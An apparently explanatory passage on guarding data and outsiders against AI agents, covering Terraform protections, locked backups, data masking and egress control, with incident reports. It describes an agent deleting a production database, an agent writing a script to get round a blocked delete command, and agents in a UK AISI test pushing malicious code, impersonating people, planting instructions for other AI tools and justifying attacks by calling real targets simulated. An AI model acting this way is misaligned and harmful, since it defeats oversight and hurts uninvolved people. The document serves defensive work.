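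HashiCorp's *Manage resource lifecycle* shows that when `destroy` would delete a resource marked `prevent_destroy`, Terraform stops with an error and suggests either switching the setting off or narrowing the command. A person may well stop and think at that point, but an agent trying to finish a clean-up could simply switch the setting off. The setting also stops working if somebody removes the resource's description from the Terraform files. AWS's own deletion protection can also be switched off with one command, without interrupting the database. Grigorev accepts that both protections only add friction. They would be much harder to bypass if the agent's role had no permission to change the database's settings.

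**Restore tests.** Every night at about 3 am, a program creates a new database from the 2 am backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. A second program checks that the copy works by counting the rows in one table. It then stops the copy, so that Grigorev pays only for storage, and deletes the previous day's copy. This proves that the backup can be restored, which he had never fully tested before, but not that it is complete, because a database that had lost most of its rows would still return a count. Comparing several tables with the day before would catch that. Deletion protection on the live database is also useful here, because the program deletes a database every day and could be given the wrong name.

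Grigorev also exports the data to files in S3 every night, independently of the database and Terraform. The next case concerns whether an agent or an administrator could also delete copies like these.

**Human execution.** After the incident, Grigorev stopped the agent from running commands or writing files in his Terraform work. It now produces a plan, which he reviews before running the commands himself. *Thinking of using AI with Terraform?* (Agunbiade, 2026) describes a version for teams, in which an automated system produces each plan with read-only credentials and applies it only after a colleague has approved the change. Agunbiade's employer, Gruntwork, sells such a system. Grigorev considers this kind of process overkill for one person, who would just be approving his own requests. He has a point about the approvals, but one person can still use read-only credentials. With those,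 the agent could still have written the plan, but AWS would have rejected its requests to create the duplicates or delete the platform.

### A saving of $5 to $10 a month

Sharing infrastructure would have saved Grigorev $60 to $120 a year. The support plan he bought that night, Business Support+, starts at $29 a month according to AWS, so one month's fee equals three to six months of those savings. He estimates that the plan raised his AWS bill by about 10%. He also lost a night and much of the next day, and his students couldn't use the platform for about 24 hours.

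Sharing makes financial sense only if:

yearly chance of a loss caused by sharing × cost of that loss < yearly saving

Suppose an incident like this one costs $5,000 in work and disruption. Even with the larger saving of $120 a year, sharing infrastructure would be worthwhile only if the chance of an incident were below 2.4% a year, or about once in 42 years. If the data were permanently lost and the loss came to $50,000, the chance would have to be below 0.24% a year. Nobody who lets an agent change production without asking could be confident that the risk is that low.

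He could also have kept the saving, which came from sharing the network and the bastion host, by giving the new site a separate Terraform project. Sharing a project created the danger. Terraform can look up a network that another project manages, so the new site could have used the platform's network with its own state file.

With separate accounts, somebody has to manage two logins. AWS also charges for Business Support+ per account, so fast help on both would cost at least $58 a month, but an account used only for experiments can stay on the free plan.

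Grigorev considered a separate account right after the incident but later decided against it, because he works alone and didn't want the extra administration. He would use separate accounts if he had a team for each service. He also told Rootly that an agent shouldn't have access to a production database. He repeated a story from social media about an agent that was blocked from using a delete command and wrote a Python script that did the same thing. By his own argument, a separate account is the better protection, and he knows he is accepting a risk by not using one.

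### The same night with two accounts

If AI Shipping Labs had its own AWS account and the agent had credentials only for that account, the Terraform project would be new at 10 pm, and an empty state file would be correct. The plan would list the new site's few resources, along with a network and a bastion host. There would be no duplicates to clean up, so the agent's work would probably end there.

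Suppose Grigorev had copied the platform's Terraform files into the new project anyway, without the state file. The agent creates a second copy of the platform in the new account. Grigorev then brings over the archive, and the agent unpacks it and runs `terraform destroy`. The state file now lists the production database, but Terraform sends its requests with the new account's credentials. The requests to delete the database fail because AWS can't find it in that account or refuses access, so the course platform stays online. The copies remain in the new account and cost money until somebody deletes them.

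The `allowed_account_ids` setting, which lists the accounts a project may use, could stop the command even earlier. A reply to CodegeassBala's question, *How can I verify which AWS account CDKTF/Terraform is targeting during plan?*, recommends it as a way to avoid changing the wrong account. If the platform's files had listed only the production account, Terraform would not have run with credentials for any other.

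As at PocketOS, separate accounts don't protect production if the agent can find production credentials on the laptop. The files in the archive might even be configured to use those credentials.

A separate account for the new site would also not protect the platform during work on the platform itself. The platform's test and live versions shared one state file, so an agent asked to delete the test version could have deleted both at some other time. Separating these two versions was more urgent than separating the new site, because the live version held all the students' work.

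## A lost television season and the protection of irreplaceable data

DataTalks.Club recovered its students' answers because AWS still had a copy. In October 2026, a Swedish production company lost the finished edit of a television season and had no working backup. The first reports blamed an AI agent. The broadcaster, TV4, denies that AI was involved but confirms the loss and the backup failure.

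### What TV4 confirmed

The production company Mastiff makes *The Challenge Sverige*, the Swedish version of an American reality contest, for TV4. The second season was due to start on 22 November. On 14 October the newspaper Aftonbladet, citing unnamed sources, reported that Mastiff had given an AI agent access to the server that held the edited episodes, and that the agent had deleted the whole project. The same sources estimated that many hundreds of days of work were lost (Örn, 2026, *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*).

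TV4 at first confirmed only a technical failure. Elmelund (2026), in *Medie*, quotes the show's press officer as saying that the production had reported an error that made edited material disappear. TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said that no AI agent had "acted independently" and blamed the "human factor". Her statement does not rule out AI, as Landymore (2026) points out in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*. TV4's investigation has since found human error and no AI involvement, according to Priestley (2026) in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*.

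TV4 doesn't appear to have published the investigation, and the newspaper's sources remain anonymous. If the server kept a log, it would show which login deleted the files. Without that evidence, the case shouldn't count as a confirmed deletion by an agent.

Nobody has reported recovering the edit. The raw footage survived, so editors are re-editing the season from scratch, and TV4 has moved the premiere to 2027. Lindqvist called the failed backup "the big problem", and she is right regardless of who deleted the files, because a working backup would have cut the delay from months to hours or days.

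### What re-creation would take

The lost edit was expensive, but it wasn't irreplaceable, because the editors still had the footage. Data is irreplaceable if no amount of money or work could re-create it, usually because it records something that happened once.

AWS's *Identify and back up all data that needs to be backed up* recommends classifying data by how critical it is, then either backing it up or making sure that it can be reproduced from other sources. Sorting by what re-creation would take shows which of the two applies:

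| Class | Examples | What re-creation takes |
|---|---|---|
| Regenerated from code | Servers and networks described in Terraform, compiled programs, scripted test data | Minutes or hours of computing |
| Rebuilt at a price | A finished edit, a trained model, hand-labelled images | Days or months of work, or a large computing bill |
| Impossible to rebuild | Original footage, measurements of a past storm, customers' records | Nothing would be enough |

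The first class needs no backup of its own, as long as the code is stored where the agent can't delete it. Cloudaware's *SUS04-BP08 Back up data only when difficult to recreate*, a copy of AWS guidance, lists backing up easily recreated data as a common mistake because it wastes storage.

Replaceable data can become irreplaceable when its source disappears. If a production company throws away its raw footage after the broadcast, the finished episodes become irreplaceable that day. Customers' records can sometimes be partly rebuilt. PocketOS's clients reconstructed many bookings from payment histories and emails, but a booking recorded nowhere else would have been lost. An agent's output can also be harder to reproduce than it looks, because the same model may give a different answer next time, and its maker may retire the model.

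For the middle class of data, whether to keep a second copy depends on cost. Suppose the lost edit represents 400 days of work at $400 a day, or $160,000 before any cost of the delay. If the finished episodes take up 5 terabytes and storage costs $25 per terabyte a month, a second copy costs $1,500 a year. It pays for itself if the yearly chance of losing the original is above about 1%.

A much smaller copy might have saved most of the work. Editing programs usually store the cuts in a project file that refers to the footage without containing it. At the same price, storing five gigabytes of project files would cost about $1.50 a year. With these files and the surviving footage, editors could have reassembled most of each episode. An organisation deciding what to copy first should therefore consider the hours of work that went into a file rather than its size.

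### Useful data without the only copy

An agent often needs realistic data but almost never needs the original. The four common ways to provide the data all prevent a mistake by the agent from destroying the original. They differ much more in how well they keep the data secret.

| Method | Secrecy | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | Protected, if nobody made it from real records | High, because odd cases are missing |
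| Masked extract | Partly protected | Moderate |
| Disposable copy | Not protected | Very low at first, then rising as the copy ages |
| Read-only access | Not protected | None for reading, but the agent can't test changes |

**Synthetic data** is made up. An agent can write a script that invents 10,000 customers in a few minutes, and nobody is harmed if it deletes or publishes them. But the invented customers will be too tidy. A real table has people who signed up twice, surnames with apostrophes, and birth dates of 1 January 1900 entered because the form required a date. Code that works on the invented table may fail on the real one. Some tools generate more realistic records by learning patterns from real ones, but they can reproduce an unusual person's record almost exactly, so their output needs checking before an agent gets it.

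**A masked extract** is a sample of real records with the identifying details removed or replaced. It keeps most of the oddities of the real data. The replacements have to be consistent across tables. If a customer has one false number in the orders table and a different one in the payments table, the agent can't connect the two.

Masking is easy to do badly. One common method replaces each phone number with a hash, a scrambled value that is always the same for the same number. But there are only a billion possible UK numbers beginning 07, and a single graphics card can hash them all within seconds and look for matches. Using a secret key to compute the hashes prevents this, as long as the agent doesn't have the key.

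The fields that remain can also identify people. In a town of 20,000, with birthdays spread evenly over 80 years, there are about 58,400 combinations of birth date and sex. About 71% of residents would have a combination that nobody else in town shares. An extract that removes names but keeps those two fields would identify most residents to anyone with a list of local birthdays. Replacing the birth date with the birth year fixes most of this problem but breaks any feature that depends on exact age.

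**A disposable copy** is a full duplicate that the agent can change or destroy. It is the best choice for rehearsing a risky operation, such as a change to a database's structure, because its data matches the live system's. A disposable copy of personal data can still leak. If the agent publishes the copy or pastes part of it into a public bug report, deleting the copy afterwards doesn't protect the people whose data was exposed. A program outside the agent's control should make the copy, because the agent would need access to the original to make it.

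The nightly restore test that Grigorev set up after the DataTalks.Club deletion produces such a copy as a by-product. If the copy were moved to a separate account, an agent could practise on yesterday's database at little extra cost. The copy would contain the students' real answers, which would need masking first.

**Read-only access** lets the agent query the real data without changing it, as Replit's agent now can. A replica is better than the live system, because one badly written query can slow a live database for everyone. The weakness is again secrecy, because whatever the agent reads also goes to the company that runs its model, unless the organisation runs the model itself.

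Television editors often work with proxies, which are small, low-resolution copies of the footage. A company could give an agent that sorts clips or suggests cuts only the proxies and a copy of the project file, so that its mistakes couldn't affect the originals. The agent couldn't judge fine focus or colour from proxies, and a leaked proxy would still reveal who wins.

### Backups that an agent can't delete

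The NCSC's *Principles for ransomware-resistant cloud backups* (2024) were written to counter criminals who destroy a victim's backups before demanding a ransom. They also suit agents well, because an agent making a mistake can have a valid credential, just as a criminal can. The safest service in these principles refuses every request to alter or delete an existing backup and keeps each one for a period the owner sets in advance.

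AWS offers this as Backup Vault Lock, at no charge beyond the storage. A vault is a container for backups. The lock has two modes. In governance mode, anyone with sufficient permissions can remove the lock, so it protects against an ordinary agent but not against one running under an administrator's login. In compliance mode, nobody can remove the lock after a grace period of at least 72 hours. According to AWS, neither the account's root user nor AWS itself can then delete a backup before its retention period ends.

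A command that sets up the lock creates it in compliance mode only if it includes the `ChangeableForDays` option. If an agent leaves the option out, AWS creates the weaker lock without reporting an error. A person should check the mode during the grace period, while mistakes can still be corrected. Otherwise, a backup set to be kept "always" will stay, and cost money, forever.

The lock has some gaps:

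- If someone closes the account, AWS deletes its locked backups after 90 days, so a service control policy should prevent closure.
- The lock doesn't prevent sharing. An agent with the right permission could still share a locked disk snapshot with an outside account, so the lock protects the data's existence and not its secrecy.
- Someone can disable a server's backup image, which blocks restoring from it until somebody enables it again.

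Since Innovation Sandbox blocks vault locks in borrowed accounts, the locked vault belongs in an account that no agent borrows.

### Separate accounts and administrators

A separate backup account offers little protection if one login administers both accounts and an agent runs under that login. The NCSC advises against any setup where control of one account is enough to lock the customer out of its backups. In a large company, different people can run the backup account. Someone working alone can use a second login on a device where no agent ever runs.

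AWS extends this to whole organisations, describing a recovery organisation with its own identity provider so that backups stay accessible even if the main organisation is compromised. That is more than a small company needs, but it would cover the case where an agent with rights in the management account damages every member account.

The direction of copying matters too. If production pushes its backups, production has to hold a credential for the backup account. An agent that finds this credential might use it to overwrite or delete backups. If the backup account pulls the data instead, it holds a read-only credential for production, and production holds nothing that works on the backups:

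1. A scheduled program in the backup account takes on a role in production that can read the data and do nothing else.
2. It copies the data into a locked vault or a bucket that keeps old versions.
3. It raises an alert if the copy fails or is much smaller than the day before.

If the backup account pulls the copies, it can read everything, so a breach of that one account could expose all the data. Pushing copies to the backup account is acceptable if the credential can only add new copies and the vault is locked.

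A pulled copy can also contain damaged data. If an agent empties a table at noon, that night's backup will contain an empty table. The NCSC therefore recommends keeping backups for a fixed time rather than keeping a fixed number. If a system keeps only the latest seven, an agent stuck in a loop that makes a backup every minute would push out every good copy in seven minutes. The same loop would cost money under a rule that keeps each copy for 30 days, but it wouldn't remove any good copies.

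An agent can also make an encrypted backup unreadable by deleting its key, so the key should be outside the agent's reach too. AWS's logically air-gapped vaults address several of these problems. AWS stores the backups in an account it owns and encrypts them with its own key. AWS's *Logically air-gapped vault* states that the vaults are always locked in compliance mode. According to the same page, they cannot currently hold copies of RDS databases, so DataTalks.Club would have needed an ordinary locked vault.

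If the account that owns such a vault becomes unusable, a team of approvers can let a different account restore from it. AWS charges nothing extra for this (AWS, 2025).

### Testing a restore

TV4 hasn't explained how the backup failed. It may never have run, or it may have left out the folder with the edit. Or it may have been a mirror, a second copy kept identical to the first, which would have deleted the season as soon as the original was deleted.

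A restore test means retrieving data from the backup and checking it. AWS's *Perform periodic recovery of the data to verify backup integrity and processes* recommends checking that the data is complete, uncorrupted and accessible, and that the recovery time and the amount of recent work lost are within the organisation's targets. In *Offline backups in an online world*, James L (2019) was already telling the NCSC's readers to test their backups regularly.

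An ordinary restore test would have found a backup that never ran or missed a folder, but not a mirror, because a mirror restores perfectly until it copies a deletion from the live system. To detect a mirror, the tester has to delete a dummy file from the live system, wait for the next backup and then try to restore the file.

Recovery tests should cover the people involved as well as the data. AWS recommends practicing before any emergency by using a different account to request access to a vault, getting the request approved and restoring a backup. It also recommends checking regularly that enough approvers are still active. A team of three that needs two approvals can't approve a request if two members have left the company.

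### From a faulty deletion to recovery

Suppose six editors share a server, and a company runs an agent there to delete old preview files. A backup account pulls a copy of the project files every night and locks it for 30 days.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The backup account pulls the project files |
| 09:00 | The editors start work |
| 15:00 | The agent deletes the project folder along with the previews |
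| 15:20 | An editor can't open an episode; the supervisor stops the agent and revokes its login |
| 15:50 | The log shows what the agent deleted, and the team chooses the 02:00 copy |
| 16:00 | A backup administrator starts restoring it to a new folder |
| 17:30 | The restore finishes |
| 18:00 | The editors have checked every episode and can work again |

The supervisor first revokes the agent's login, because an agent that is still running might delete the restored files too. The administrator then restores the files to a new folder so that a bad copy can't overwrite anything that survived.

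hours lost = people × (hours worked since the last good copy + hours waiting) + hours spent on recovery

Six editors each lose six hours of work and wait for three more. If the recovery takes two hours of the administrator's time, the total is 6 × (6 + 3) + 2 = 56 hours. Without a backup, 400 days of work would be lost, or 3,200 hours at eight hours a day.

Hourly copies would limit the work lost to at most an hour each and reduce the total to 26 hours. Most of those hours would be spent waiting for the restore, so the next improvement should be to make it faster. Copying every ten minutes would save only another five hours.

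If the agent had deleted only the sound files for one episode, and nobody opened that episode for six weeks, the last good daily copy would have expired. The NCSC's example of a retention policy keeps daily backups for a month and monthly ones for a year. A monthly copy would still have the sound files, but up to a month of changes could be lost. The policy keeps about 42 copies, which would cost around $5 a month for 5 gigabytes of project files at the earlier price. For 5 terabytes of finished episodes, 42 full copies would cost $5,250 a month. Raw footage doesn't change after filming, so it needs only one or two locked copies.

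Long locks are a problem for personal data because a company can't erase a customer's record from a locked backup until the lock expires, even if the customer asks. A lock of a month or two usually gives the company enough time to notice a deletion and still lets it honour erasure requests reasonably soon.

### Moving an experiment's results out

An experiment in a disposable account can produce something worth keeping, which should go to a bucket in another account before the wipe.

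Before the agent starts, someone should decide which results matter and sort them the same way as other data. Graphs that a script draws from a table can be redrawn, so only the script and the table need to be copied out of the account. A trained model is worth copying if retraining it would cost more than storing it. Measurements from a live service and the agent's transcript can't be reproduced exactly, so they should be copied first. A result is much more useful if the code, the software versions, the agent's instructions and the name of the model are saved with it.

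The drop-off bucket shouldn't have a long lock. An agent that exports 10 terabytes of temporary files into storage locked for a year would commit the company to $3,000 of charges. It is better to keep exports for a few weeks and have a person move the valuable ones to a locked vault.

Whoever reviews files exported from the sandbox should treat them like an attachment from a stranger, because the agent may have picked up harmful code or instructions during the experiment. If the agent worked with personal data, the results may contain some of it. A summary table can include a group with only one person in it, and a model can memorise records from its training data. Personal data could therefore leak through an approved export even if the disposable copy never left the sandbox.

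The exporting program can confirm that each file arrived intact by comparing the checksums of the original and the copy. A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents. This check doesn't show whether the right files were chosen, so somebody should open the results in their new location, and run any code, before the lease ends.

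## A UK AI Security Institute test and outbound internet access

A locked backup protects only the organisation that runs the agents. In July 2026, agents under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, used their internet access to act against people unconnected to the experiment. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project.

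### What happened outside the test

The agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, a common exercise for measuring a model's hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, an agent acted on the live internet in ways AISI hadn't approved.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
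|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real project on GitHub and used invented identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent people harmful files and left instructions where it expected other people's AI tools to follow them. One member of the public was suspicious and opened the code only in an isolated environment. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

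Mythos 5 went beyond the test in 21% of its runs. That figure may be too high for an agent starting fresh, because the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub explaining how to reuse its accounts, and later agents found and used them. Giving each agent its own cloud account wouldn't have prevented this, since the agents could all reach the same public site.

### The settings that allowed it

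AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It had also switched off the filters that developers use to block hacking requests. Both choices were common in such tests. AISI says that no agent escaped its sandbox or attacked the institute's own systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber testing.

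A mistake in some of the task instructions led agents to believe they couldn't succeed within the intended limits. But agents with correct instructions sometimes did the same things. AISI hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it hadn't thought this necessary for models trained to behave well.

An instruction might not have helped much. When AISI (2026) replayed the scenario, telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person didn't lower the rate of attacks. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5. AISI concludes that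 a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

Anthropic had the opposite problem in four earlier incidents, in which its models got into other organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the models had been told they had no internet access, but somebody had misconfigured the environment and left it connected. A team can catch this mistake by trying to connect from inside the environment to an outside address it controls before each run. If the connection succeeds, the run shouldn't start.

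### Why an account boundary doesn't protect outsiders

An account boundary governs requests to the owner's cloud resources. If an agent on a server in a sandbox account posts a message on GitHub, the message goes from the server to GitHub without an AWS API call, so AWS has no request to check against its policies. Even an SCP that denies everything wouldn't stop the message. When a lease in Innovation Sandbox ends, a server that is still running can keep contacting strangers until the wipe deletes it.

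The other limits on a sandbox account don't help much either. Posting a message costs almost nothing, so a spending cap doesn't prevent it. A $5 budget would not have made the DN42 agent's dealings with volunteers any less unwelcome. Wiping the account doesn't remove what the agent has published elsewhere, and AISI needed GitHub's help to clean up after its agents. CloudTrail doesn't record these messages. Another AWS feature, VPC Flow Logs, can record which addresses a server contacted and how much data it sent, but not the content.

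An SCP can still help indirectly, by stopping the agent from changing the network. Without one, an agent with administrator rights can simply give its network a new connection to the internet. A more secure arrangement has three parts:

1. The organisation builds the network in an account that the agent can't use, and shares part of it with the sandbox account. The agent can start servers there but can't change where their traffic goes.
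2. Somebody deletes the default networks that come with a new AWS account, because these are connected to the internet.
3. An SCP stops the agent from creating networks or internet connections of its own.

Lambda functions need a separate rule. By default they run on an AWS-managed network with internet access, so an agent on a closed network could create a function that reaches outside. The SCP should deny any function that isn't attached to the organisation's own network. Some other hosted services need the same check.

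### Four levels of egress control

Egress control limits which outside addresses an environment can contact. The strictest level is the safest for outsiders but prevents the most experiments.

| Level | What the agent can reach | Experiments it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| No outside connection | Machines inside the environment | Anything that needs new software or an outside service |
| Internal copies of software packages | The above, plus a store of packages | Anything that needs live websites, data or services |
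| Approved list through a logged proxy | The above, plus named sites | Open-ended research on the web |
| Open access with monitoring | Any site | None |

With no outside connection, an agent can still analyse a dataset, test existing code or study a suspicious program. But it needs to reach its own model, which usually runs on another company's computers. One solution is to run the agent program outside the closed network and have it send commands in. The team should then check that the program has no web tools, since an agent that can search or post from outside isn't cut off. A closed AWS network also looks up outside domain names by default, and a lookup can carry a small amount of data out, so the organisation should block those lookups too.

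Internal copies of packages are enough for a lot of coding work. The agent can install libraries from a server inside the network, but it can't send anything to the people who publish them. It also can't test a shop's checkout against a payment company's real service, so someone would have to provide an imitation. If the package server fetches anything an agent requests, the agent rarely has to wait, but the server can bring in harmful software. If a person has to approve each new package, an agent working overnight may be stuck until morning.

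A proxy is a server that passes requests on to other sites. It can block requests to any site that isn't on a list and record the rest. This level suits an agent that needs, say, a weather service and the documentation for two programming libraries. Many programs use a proxy only because a setting specifies one, and an agent can clear that setting. The proxy therefore has to be the network's only route out, so that requests that bypass it fail.

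### Approved sites that accept uploads

An approved list limits which sites an agent can reach, but not what it does on them. GitHub is an obvious site to approve for a coding agent because so much software comes from it, but it also lets users post comments, propose changes to strangers' projects and publish files. An approved list that included GitHub would have blocked some of the agent's other contacts with outsiders in AISI's test, but not the malicious code.

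Leaving the agent without a GitHub login helps, but the agents in AISI's test made their own accounts, and an agent might also find a stray credential, as the one at PocketOS did. Uploads are also hard to filter out. Web traffic is encrypted, so an ordinary proxy can read little more than the site's name. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can read more, but blocking all outgoing data would also break ordinary downloads, because git sends data to the site to request files. It is usually simpler to copy the few projects the agent needs into the closed network and remove GitHub from the list of allowed sites.

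Cloud storage has the same weakness. Every customer's S3 buckets have similar addresses, so an allowlist that includes all of S3 also lets an agent upload files to a stranger's bucket. AWS lets customers attach a policy to a private S3 connection so that the connection reaches only their own organisation's buckets. Anyone who lets agents export results to S3 should use a private connection with this policy and close any other route to S3.

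### Open access and the limits of monitoring

Some experiments need the open web. A company testing how well an agent compares suppliers, for example, can't list every site in advance. Monitoring is then the main safeguard, and it often works too late. In AISI's test, the unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and nobody noticed for about three days, until an alert about unusual outgoing data on the morning of the 28th. Staff ended every run within an hour of that alert.

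Faster detection alone wouldn't have been enough, because nobody can take back a message that a stranger has already read. The system should hold the riskiest requests, such as posting, sending files or creating accounts, until a person approves them. Reviewing these requests is manageable if the agent mostly reads and posts only a few times a day.

The monitor also shouldn't rely on the agent's explanation. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make monitoring harder. If the agent's reasoning wrongly states that the target is part of the simulation, a monitor that reads it may let the action through. A program that compares the destination with a list of the simulated machines would stop the action regardless of the agent's reasoning.

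The best argument for open internet access in AISI's test was that real attackers have it, so a test without it might underestimate what a model can do. But Järviniemi and colleagues saw the same kind of attack in simulated copies of the test, where no outsider was at risk. A model may act differently if it suspects a simulation. They recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence anyway, which is reasonable because Mythos 5 also described real people as simulated. Finding no bad behaviour in a simulation is weaker evidence than finding some. Few companies need this kind of realism, and most of their coding agents could work with internal packages and a short list of approved sites.

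### What the organisations changed

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. On 1 October it announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it was resuming most of its testing. With support from the NCSC, it had tightened controls on internet access, started monitoring tests while they run and reassessed how it designs them. In August, AISI had promised to make staff justify internet access each time and to check that agents can solve each task in the intended way.

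Both organisations also searched their records for similar behaviour. By early August AISI had scanned about 40,000 transcripts of past tests, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents, but it missed a set of tests that also had internet access and contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, Claude reviewed those, and the search found no further incidents of similar severity. Logs of each environment's network connections would have shown more directly which tests had been online.

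In October, US agencies led by CISA (the civilian cyber security agency) and the NSA responded with voluntary advice on securing sandboxes for model tests. *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (Johnson, 2026) calls it the federal government's most detailed advice on the subject. The Australian government followed on 12 November with *Securing AI testing environments*, which warns against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. It tells organisations to work out in advance how an agent could misuse its network access, and to rehearse an emergency shutdown.

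### The European inquiry

The European Commission is looking into separate incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was evaluating had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Anthropic incident involved the models that a misconfiguration had left online.

The Commission's AI Office sent both companies requests for information in October, after judging the documents they had volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. The questions covered security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also asked whether the agents had affected any organisations based in the EU.

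As of 6 December the Commission had not announced a formal investigation and said it was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that Bloomberg's sources expect proceedings to open in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales for breaking the AI Act.

The Act exempts research, and some legal experts doubt that the Act covers incidents during testing. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could instead treat them as a failure to assess the risks of internal research. The exemption would be easier to defend if the agents had stayed inside the companies' own systems, but they reached organisations that had not agreed to take part.
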